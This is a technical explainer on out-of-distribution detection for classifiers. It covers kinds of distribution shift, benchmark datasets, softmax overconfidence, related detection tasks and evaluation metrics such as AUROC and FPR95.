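# Out-of-distribution detection: definitions, standard benchmarks and their limits

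## What is out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different probability distribution from the system's training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), and call inputs from the same distribution as the training data in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because most trained models return an answer to any input of the right format, even if the training data contained nothing like it. A detector gives each input a score, and the system can refer inputs that score badly to a person or respond with a cautious default instead of an ordinary answer.

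*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) released 70,000 small greyscale images of products from the online retailer Zalando, in ten categories: T-shirt, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. The images have the same format as MNIST, an older and very popular set of handwritten digits, so that code written for the digits would also run on the clothes. A classifier trained on the clothes will therefore also run on the digits. It can only answer with one of its ten categories, so it labels a handwritten 7 as a trouser, a sandal or whichever other category scores highest.

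A network's confidence can help separate digits like the 7 from clothes, but how well it does so depends on the network. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Kristiadi and colleagues trained an ordinary five-layer network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded the probability it gave to its own answer. A cut-off low enough to keep 95% of the clothing images also let through 73.5% of the digits. The network was more confident about a random clothing image than a random digit 79.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), Meinke and Hein made the same comparison on the same datasets with a larger network and a different training recipe, and got 96.7%. Each figure describes one network on one pair of datasets, not how different digits are from clothes.

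### Distributions of inputs and labels

Write X for an input, here a grid of 28 by 28 pixel values, and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

The first factor describes which inputs turn up and how often, the second which label is right for a given input.

For photographs of clothes, the distribution is whatever the procedure for producing examples yields, including any accidental features, because nobody can write down P(X,Y) directly. For Fashion-MNIST, Xiao and colleagues took front-view thumbnails from Zalando's website, trimmed, shrank and sharpened them, inverted their brightness and converted them to grey. They left out white products, which show up poorly against the pale background. A white T-shirt is therefore outside this distribution, as is a handwritten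 7, although "T-shirt" is still the right label for the shirt.

Machine learning normally assumes that test inputs are independent draws from the same P(X,Y) as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Benchmark designers can make it true. Xiao and colleagues, for example, randomly picked 6,000 images of each category for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing, so accuracy on the test images is good evidence of accuracy on further images from the same procedure. Nothing enforces the assumption once a system is in use. Yang and colleagues give the example of people uploading selfies to a food classifier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) calls the usual arrangement an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which the system need only work if the training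 and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds.

### From an image to a probability

A neural classifier processes an image in layers. The last layer but one produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, which serve as the network's internal description of the image. These are its features. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes, and f_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x, the formula is

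$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The K results are positive and sum to one. The network predicts the class with the largest value. That value is the maximum softmax probability, which people usually call the network's confidence. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label on each training example. Every training example belongs to one of the K classes, so training never includes a case where the network should decline to answer.

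The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If nine of the ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the tenth class gets 69%. If the tenth is 5, it gets 94%. Subtracting 100 from all ten logits leaves that 94% unchanged, because the factor e^(−100) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. So even if a handwritten 7 produces very little evidence for any garment, the network can still assign 94% to "trouser" if that logit is 5 higher than the others. The 94% is a share among ten classes that assumes one of them is correct, so it does not include the probability that the image shows clothing at all.

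Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a network that misread only 1.69% of MNIST's test digits. Its average confidence was 91% on images of random noise and 92% on letters in printed typefaces, compared with 86% on the test digits it misread.

*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang et al., 2017) describes a classifier that separates squares from circles with a boundary. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it is very confident that an input far away on the circles' side is a circle, even if no circle in the training data was anywhere near it.

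Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks, which include most standard image classifiers. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, each logit equals α times a fixed number, plus a constant. The gap between the largest logit and the rest therefore grows in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. The result holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in a region.

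Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. To test whether images cause the same problem, they scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. For ordinary networks trained on four different datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. They also proved that a radial basis function network, an older design whose outputs depend on distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from all of those examples. This overconfidence therefore comes from how a particular family of networks extrapolates, and not all classifiers share it.

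Confidence can still help with detection. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the network's confidence on noise averaged 91%, but its confidence on genuine digits was usually even higher. A random digit received higher confidence than a random noise image 90% of the time, and higher confidence than a random typeface letter 85% of the time. Their method uses confidence only to rank inputs, for which it carries some information even though it is badly off as a probability of being right.

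### Where the task came from

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that statisticians studied outliers for decades before researchers worried about deep networks. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) made an early link to neural networks. Bishop observed that industry was reluctant to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified inputs unlike the training data as an important possible source of error, gave a procedure for measuring how novel an input is, and tried it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

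In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed the problem among research questions about accidents in AI systems. Their running example is a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They also mention speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which perform badly on noisy ones but with high confidence. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name "out-of-distribution detection" in a paper that October. Their paper also supplied the form of test that most later work has used.

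In this kind of benchmark, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, treat that dataset's test examples as ID and a second dataset as OOD, and measure how well the score separates the two. Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data, but anyone could download these datasets and repeat the comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared MNIST digits with handwritten characters, typeface letters, grey photographs and noise. They also compared film reviews with product reviews, and newspaper text with tweets and blogs. In one variant, they trained on 15 newsgroup topics and used five other topics as the OOD set.

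Hendrycks and Gimpel's results ranged from 99%, for digits against one kind of noise, to 61%, for newspaper text against blogs, on a scale where 50% is chance. The newsgroup test scored 75%. They reasonably noted that the blogs were unusually close to the training data, so even in this first paper the results depended heavily on the choice of second dataset. No one has a sample of everything that is not a handwritten digit, so each test has to pick something to stand in for it.

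A handful of datasets fill these roles again and again:

- MNIST: 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, dating from 1998.
- Fashion-MNIST: the Zalando clothing images, in the same size and format.
- notMNIST: letters from A to J in many typefaces, also small and grey.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 is a companion set with 100 classes.
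- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): small colour images of digits, cropped from photographs of buildings.
- ImageNet: a very large collection of photographs from the web. The version in common use has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images.
- Half-moons, or two moons: artificial points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. With only two coordinates, a researcher can plot the classifier's confidence everywhere.

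### Detecting an unfamiliar input and generalising to it

Amodei and colleagues list two things one might want from a model when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. One is that it often performs well on the new distribution, and the other is that it can detect when it is performing badly. The first is generalisation and the second is detection, and they call for different responses to the same input.

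A clothing classifier can't generalise to the handwritten 7, because no garment is the right answer and even a better classifier would have to name one, so the useful response is to flag the image. The white T-shirt does have a right answer, and a good classifier might well find it. A detector that rejects the shirt is correct about where the image came from, but it discards a correct label. Hospitals face this problem when a new scanner produces slightly different images of the same diseases.

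Definitions of the task differ on whether to reject the shirt. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines detection broadly, as rejecting any input dissimilar to the training set. Under this definition, the shirt might be rejected, depending on how much dissimilarity one tolerates. For Yang and colleagues, the central case is an input from a class absent from the training data, for which the model should make no prediction. Most research uses changes of appearance that don't affect the class to test generalisation. Under this second definition, the detector should accept the shirt.

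Detecting OOD inputs is also different from detecting misclassified ones. The best of the many classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tried on Fashion-MNIST labelled 89.7% of the test images correctly. The images it got wrong were still ID, because they came from the same procedure as the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two tasks as separate problems, though they used the same confidence score for both. A shirt that looks like a T-shirt may reasonably get low confidence. Flagging it is a false alarm in OOD detection, but may be what the user wants when the task is to catch mistakes.

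Being good at one of these does not make a model good at the other. Li and colleagues imagine a model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It could classify every car and truck correctly, in any weather and from any angle, and still call a dog a truck with great confidence, because its training never required it to learn what separates dogs from vehicles. Conversely, Amodei and colleagues point out that it may be possible to estimate that a model's error rate is high even when the new data are too different for accurate predictions.

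How useful a detection is depends on what can happen next. Yang and colleagues want a self-driving car to warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. Amodei and colleagues caution that asking a person may not be possible in time-critical situations, and the system then needs a safe action it can take on its own.

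## How do covariate shift, new classes and anomalies differ?

A white T-shirt and a handwritten 7 are both outside the distribution of Fashion-MNIST, but only the T-shirt belongs to one of the dataset's ten categories. Statisticians, detection researchers and anomaly researchers each have their own terms for such differences, and sometimes use the same term for different things.

Suppose a classifier has learned to read handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and is then given five new images: a typed 3, a blurred 3, a very oddly written 3, a handwritten 9 and a photograph of a shoe. The training data contain no typed or blurred digits, but the odd 3 comes from the same group of writers as the training data, one of whom has strange handwriting.

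### Covariate, label and concept shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in testing. They took the name from the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

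and the types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Covariates are input variables. Under covariate shift, their distribution, P(X), changes between training and testing, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The term comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). In an example by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, each input is a single number x, which belongs to class 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.2)). The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the test inputs around −1 and 1. An input of 1 belongs to class 1 with probability 99.3% in both settings, but such inputs are nearly three times as common in testing.

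The old labels remain valid under covariate shift, so a statistician can correct for it by reweighting, which means counting each training example in proportion to how much more common such inputs are in testing than in training. This works only if the training set includes inputs like those in testing. The digit reader's training set contains no typed digits, so reweighting can't prepare it for the typed 3.

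Under label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In another of their examples, two classes are equally common in training, but class 1 makes up 70% of the test data. An input halfway between the two classes is equally probable under either, so its chance of belonging to class 1 rises from 50% in training to 70% in testing. Label shift can therefore change P(Y|X), and with it the best prediction for an ambiguous input.

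Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. In the simplest case, P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, so a shape that a digit classifier learned to label as a 7 in the United States could be a 1 in Europe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another cause, in which the definition of a label changes as new knowledge arrives.

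Papers do not always define covariate shift the same way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one that defined it as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning, and another that gave two non-equivalent definitions. They propose using the term only for problems in which the inputs determine the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. For problems in which the label determines the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms, they use "concept shift" to mean that P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) does not.

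In handwriting, as in diagnosis, the label arguably causes the input, since a writer decides to write a 3 before drawing it. A camera that blurs every digit changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y), so by this definition it causes a concept shift. Most papers on OOD detection would call it a covariate shift.

### New appearances and new classes

Detection researchers usually use "covariate shift" to mean that a known class appears with a different look. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, lists lighting, style and quality among the things that may vary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The typed 3 and the blurred 3 are covariate-shifted in this sense.

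Detection researchers use "covariate shift" more loosely than statisticians do. They normally call an input covariate-shifted when it is an individual image that looks different from anything typical of the training data. In the statistical sense, a covariate shift may consist entirely of ordinary inputs in new proportions, for instance if more of the writers slant their digits, so that no single image looks out of place.

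Yang and colleagues' other main category is semantic shift, in which new classes appear. They write it as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P is the training distribution and P′ the test distribution. Taken literally, this formula also covers ordinary label shift, in which the classes stay the same but their frequencies change. For example, the digits 0 to 7 might each make up 12.5% of the training set, while a later batch of forms contains only those digits but half of them are 3s. The two label distributions differ, but every image still shows a class from the training set, so there is nothing to reject.

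Yang and colleagues mean something narrower, since they also write that a detector should reject inputs whose class lies outside the support of the training labels, the set of labels with non-zero probability. *COOkeD* repeats the inequality but adds the condition that new classes appear. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, requires that the training and test sets share no labels. This requirement suits the OOD half of a benchmark but not a working system, where 9s arrive mixed with 3s. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) allows for the mixture by defining new labels as those that occur in testing but not in the training set.

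All of these depend on whether an input's true label is one of the training labels. How often each label occurs is irrelevant, and one can apply the criterion to a single image, which is what a detector has to judge. The surplus of 3s is still detectable, but only from a batch. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, use the term "group anomaly" for related observations that are unusual as a set, even if each is normal on its own.

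The criterion assumes that every input has a definite true label. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog so corrupted that it is unclear whether "dog" is still the right label. A 3 too blurred for anyone to read raises the same problem.

The phrase "semantic shift" has rival definitions. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as a change in P(Y|X), which merges it with concept shift. Their example is a dog-and-cat classifier given an image of a fox. If the fox looks like a dog, the definition makes sense, because an image that would have been labeled "dog" is now labeled "fox". The definition makes less sense for an image of a shoe. The training distribution gives such an image zero probability, so P(Y|X) is undefined there and can't be compared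 with the new one.

### Five neighbouring tasks

Yang and colleagues use four distinctions to organise five research tasks that had developed largely in isolation. The first three are whether the shift to detect is covariate or semantic, whether the normal data contain one class or several, and whether the system must also classify in-distribution inputs. The fourth is between inductive tasks, in which a system learns from training data and is then given new inputs, and transductive tasks, in which it receives all the data at once.

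| Task | Shift to detect | Classes in the normal data | Must classify ID inputs? | Data | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one group | No | Train, then test | Defects in manufactured products |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or one-class novelty detection | Semantic | One | No | Train, then test | Train on one digit, detect the other nine |
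| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Several | No | Train, then test | Train on six digits, detect the other four |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | Train, then test | The same split, but also read the six known digits |
| OOD detection | Semantic | Usually several | Yes, with some exceptions | Train, then test | Train on CIFAR-10, detect SVHN |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority contains | No | All at once | Find a few stray digits in a collection of one digit |

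Anomalies can be sensory or semantic. A scratched product is a sensory anomaly because it looks different but is still the same kind of product. A steak is a semantic anomaly among photographs of hot dogs. Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection pose the same problem, and Yang and colleagues say they differ mainly in attitude. People who look for anomalies often expect errors, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties hope to learn from them, perhaps by adding a new class to the model.

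For the digit reader, novelty detection would mean flagging the 9 without having to identify the digits in the other images. Open-set recognition would also require reading the 3s correctly. OOD detection in Yang and colleagues' sense has the same two requirements but belongs to a different research tradition. Open-set researchers usually divide one dataset into known and unknown classes and discourage training on extra data, whereas OOD researchers usually take the unknown inputs from other datasets, and some train on outside examples.

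Outlier detection differs from the other tasks because it has no clean training set to define what is normal. The detector receives all the images at once and judges what is normal from the majority. A single 9 among thousands of 3s would be an outlier, but if 9s made up 40% of the images, they would be hard to call outliers.

Other researchers define these categories differently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) links OOD detection to semantic shift and anomaly detection to covariate shift, which leaves no obvious place for semantic anomalies. The amount of research in each area has also changed. Miyai, Yang and colleagues surveyed work based on models such as CLIP in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). CLIP learned from images paired with text and classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names.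 They found no open-set recognition papers of this kind at leading venues up to June 2024, because OOD researchers had taken over the practice of splitting one dataset by class. Work on semantic anomalies had also nearly stopped, partly because scores on the common one-class tests had reached about 99%.

CLIP also makes it harder to define OOD by the training data, which was so broad that it may well have included shoes, 9s and typed 3s. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an OOD input for such a model as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named. If a user names the digits from 0 to 7, the 9 is OOD. If the user then adds "nine" to the list, the same image becomes ID, with no change to the model or its training data.

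### Why an anomaly need not be OOD

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make this exact, they write p⁺ for the probability density of normal data, and choose a threshold τ. The set of anomalies contains every point at which the density is no higher than the threshold:

$$\mathcal{A}=\{x : p^{+}(x)\le\tau\}$$

Someone has to define "normal", and the definition may depend on context. Ruff and colleagues note that a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic.

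The formula depends on how probable x is, not on where x came from. About 95% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall between −1.96 and 1.96. If τ is the density at those two points, everything further out is an anomaly, including about 5% of draws from the distribution itself. Like those draws, the oddly written 3 is improbable but still ID, because it came from the training distribution.

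An input can also be an anomaly for one system and ID for another, because the two have different standards of normality. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes anomaly detection in medical imaging as mostly finding disease by how a scan differs from healthy ones. OOD detection additionally checks whether a diagnostic model should be reading the scan. A scan with a tumour may be an anomaly relative to healthy patients but ID for a classifier trained on many tumour scans.

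Some authors call something an anomaly if it comes from a different distribution than the normal data, an outlier if it is a rare draw from the distribution of normal data, and a novelty if it comes from a new region as that distribution changes over time. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, the normal data are cats, so a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier, and a new breed of cat a novelty. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) makes the same distinction using horses, with a zebra as the anomaly, a small breed called the Falabella as the outlier, and a new breed as the novelty. By these definitions, the odd 3 is an outlier and not an anomaly.

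However, *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) reports that researchers disagree on how to separate the three terms. Ruff and colleagues themselves call all three cases anomalies, because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. This report follows their usage, so an anomaly can be a rare ID input or an OOD one.

### Why an OOD input need not look anomalous

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a one-dimensional example. The training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a much smaller variance, ε². Under the training distribution, the log density of a point x is

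$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi)-\tfrac{x^2}{2}$$

The average value of x² is 1 for the training data and ε² for the OOD data. With ε = 0.1, the average log density is therefore 0.495 higher for the OOD data than for the training data. Nearly all the OOD points lie within 0.3 of zero, where the training density is highest, so a rule that flags only improbable points would miss them.

We may not be able to tell whether a single value is OOD. In this example, 0.05 could have come from either distribution. A large sample would reveal the difference because the OOD values are tightly bunched, but a detector that processes one input at a time cannot use this evidence.

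Images can present a similar difficulty. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog whose fur resembles that of some cats may be closer to those cats, pixel by pixel, than different cat breeds are to one another. If the normal data contain only cats, the dog belongs to a new class, but a detector has to measure the right features to detect it.

### Which differences should count?

Under the most literal definition, an input is OOD if it comes from any distribution other than the training distribution. Farquhar and Gal (2022) call this "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four separate types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and provide a template for stating which shifts a piece of research considers.

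Going by these names, the blurred 3 belongs to a transformed distribution, while the 9 and the shoe belong to the complement of the known digits. A method that handles blur well may be unable to recognise that a digit is new, so a claim of success on "OOD data" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the type. The literal definition also covers trivial differences. Digits from two post offices would almost certainly have slightly different distributions, but few people would want a system to reject all the post from one of them.

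For most classification tasks, Yang and colleagues count only new classes as OOD. Researchers can usually apply this definition by comparing two lists of labels. Guérin and colleagues, who criticize OOD detection generally, agree that new classes are the better-defined case. A dinosaur image is clearly OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but they see no obvious point at which a gradually brightened image becomes OOD. In their example, a moderate brightness change reduced a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of the images correctly.

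In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that OOD detection is "too broad to be meaningful" until one specifies a context, by which they mean the task, since it determines which factors of variation matter. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous if the task is to classify scenes, but if the task is to recognise the object in the foreground, the answer is "bed" and the kitchen should make no difference. They add that anyone who wants an object recogniser to be less certain about a bed in a kitchen is in effect asking for a biased model, one that relies on a bed's usual surroundings instead of recognising the bed.

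For object recognition, Ahmed and Courville's view leads to much the same result as Yang and colleagues' definition, because the relevant factor is the identity of the object. A model should tolerate differences in cameras or image compression and flag unknown objects. But Ahmed and Courville do not limit relevant differences to wholly new categories. They consider a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, shown to a classifier that knows only the two parent species. In their view, the classifier should ideally split its prediction evenly between "lion" and "tiger" rather than reject the image as unknown.

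Their argument explains why the same image can reasonably be OOD for one system and ID for another. In practice, though, someone has to name the relevant factors in advance, and people often want a detector for the changes they failed to foresee. An engineer who lists digit identity as the only relevant factor has decided that a camera fault is irrelevant unless it makes the digits unreadable.

Another approach starts from what the model can do. Yang and colleagues extend their main definition to describe an OOD input as one to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". We can test on labelled examples whether a model can generalise, but "does not want to" refers to a decision by the people responsible for the model about whether it should.

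Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, build on what the model can do. They propose to detect the inputs that a deployed model cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause. Guérin and colleagues make a similar proposal under a different name. They write f(x) for the model's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one, and define the model's scope as

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

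An input is "out of model scope" if the model doesn't classify it correctly. Every input from a new class is out of scope, because the model has no correct answer to give. A blurred 3 is out of scope only if the model misreads it, so two models trained on the same data may have different scopes.

This is a clear definition of error and suits a safety monitor well. It is less convincing as a definition of OOD, because it includes ordinary mistakes on ID inputs and excludes strange inputs that the model classifies correctly. Guérin and colleagues accept this and present their proposal as a replacement for OOD detection in evaluating monitors, arguing that OOD detection was only a proxy for finding errors.

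The strictest approach treats any departure from the training conditions as out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues accept it for models that are not meant to transfer to new conditions, such as some game-playing systems, and for uses where mistakes have serious consequences or privacy is at stake, such as medical imaging. They write this condition as P(X) ≠ P′(X), which has the same flaw as their formula for new classes, because a changed mix of familiar inputs satisfies it even though no individual input should be rejected.

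Hong and colleagues adapt the strict approach to medicine. With advice from a medical expert, they list seven factors that can shift: the type of scan, the part of the body, the angle of view, the image quality, the acquisition procedure, the disease or structure of interest, and the group of patients. They count a change in any of these as OOD, but they don't treat all changes alike. Suppose a model trained to tell two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays receives a CT slice and a low-contrast X-ray, both from patients with one of those conditions. Yang and colleagues' scheme classes both images as covariate shift. Hong and colleagues call the CT slice a contextual shift and would always reject it, because the model's prediction on that type of scan would be meaningless. The low-contrast X-ray keeps many familiar features, so the model may still classify it correctly. Whether a system should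 reject such images is a separate question from what to call them.

### The five images under each definition

The table below applies these definitions to the digit reader. The column on relevance to the task follows Ahmed and Courville, on the assumption that the task is to say which digit an image shows.

| Image | From outside the training distribution? | From a new class? | Improbable under the training distribution? | Different in a way relevant to the task? | Outside the model's scope? |
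|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed 3 | Yes | No | Probably | No | Only if misread |
| Blurred 3 | Yes | No | Probably | No, if still legible | Only if misread |
| Very odd handwritten 3 | No | No | Yes | No | Only if misread |
| Handwritten 9 | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a shoe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three 3s cause nearly all the disagreement. The typed 3 is OOD under the strict approach because the training procedure produced only handwriting, but its correct label is the same as any other 3's. Its entry in the relevance column depends on the task. If the system had to check that a person had filled in a form by hand, it would need to detect typing, and the identity of the digit would be irrelevant.

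The odd 3 is difficult for the strict approach. It is ID because of where it came from, so a perfect detector would accept it, but a detector that rejects improbable inputs would probably flag it. As with the shirt that looks like a T-shirt, the flag would be a false alarm in OOD detection but might still catch a classification error.

A single image cannot show whether label shift or concept shift has occurred. Label shift would occur if the office began to receive far more 3s, and concept shift if it adopted a new convention in which the familiar shape of a 1 meant 7. A detector that examined only the images would miss the concept shift because the images would look normal.

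Both the 9 and the shoe belong to new classes, but the 9 is much harder to detect. *COOkeD* describes near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing considerably in appearance. The 9 is near-OOD because it is in the same kind of handwriting as the known digits, and a hastily written 9 may resemble a 4 or a 7. The shoe is far-OOD, and a detector could probably reject it from its shading and outline even if it couldn't tell the digits apart.

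## How is detection turned into a yes-or-no decision and scored?

A working detector has to accept or reject each image, usually by comparing the image's score with a threshold. Its reported performance therefore depends partly on how researchers set the threshold and count the errors.

### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input x a score s(x), with higher scores meaning that x looks more like the training data. It accepts x as ID if s(x) is at least a threshold λ and otherwise flags it as OOD. For a classifier, the simplest score is the maximum softmax probability.

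Designers rarely have a sample of the OOD inputs a system will receive, so they usually set λ using ID data alone. They compute scores for ID examples that the network did not train on, then set λ so that 5% of the scores fall below it. With 10,000 held-out clothing images, λ is just above the 500th lowest score. Designers use held-out images because networks tend to be more confident on their training examples, so a threshold based on training examples would be too high and would flag more than 5% of new clothing images.

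This procedure keeps false alarms near 5% as long as the ID inputs keep coming from the same distribution. It does not control how many OOD inputs the detector catches, which depends on where their scores fall and so varies between OOD datasets.

### ROC curves, AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

Every threshold has a false-alarm rate (the share of ID inputs flagged) and a detection rate (the share of OOD inputs flagged). Raising λ increases both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. If the score carries no information, the curve is the diagonal between those two points.

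AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}})>s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}})=s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more ID-like than ID inputs.

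FPR95 describes a single point on the curve. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The 73.5% of digits that Kristiadi and colleagues' clothing classifier accepted is an FPR95.

AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. If OOD is the class to find, recall is the detection rate and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Precision depends on the proportion of test inputs that are OOD, so AUPR does too. A random score gets an AUPR of about 0.5 if half the test inputs are OOD, but about 0.01 if 1% are.

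Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID as the positive class, others treat OOD as positive, and a few don't specify. AUROC is the same either way, but AUPR and FPR95 are not. If OOD is positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls OOD the positive class but still sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Readers can't safely compare two FPR95 figures without checking how each was defined.

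### The best test when the alternative is known

Because "OOD" can refer to any distribution other than the training distribution, a detector that works well on some OOD inputs may fail on others. Suppose, though, that we know exactly which distribution the OOD inputs come from.

In that case, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best possible test. It flags an input when the likelihood ratio

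$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

is above a cut-off. No other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more OOD inputs. As this holds at every false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio also has the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out.

Li and colleagues use an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs come from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2,1). The ratio is

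$$\frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=e^{2x-2}$$

This rises with x, so the best test flags every x above some cut-off. A cut-off of 1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs and 64% of OOD inputs. An OOD draw minus an ID draw is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2. The OOD draw is therefore larger 92.1% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.921.

Now suppose we know the ID distribution perfectly but nothing about the alternative. It seems natural to flag inputs with low density under N(0,1). The density is highest at zero and falls equally on both sides, so this test flags inputs far from zero in either direction. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags inputs below −1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 52% of OOD inputs.

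The AUROC is the probability that an OOD draw y is further from zero than an ID draw x, which happens when y − x and y + x have the same sign. The difference and the sum are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.9214, so the AUROC is 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855.

The density test does worse because half of its false alarms come from the left tail, where OOD inputs almost never appear. For example, it flags x = −3, although that value is about 3,000 times more likely under the ID distribution than under the OOD one.

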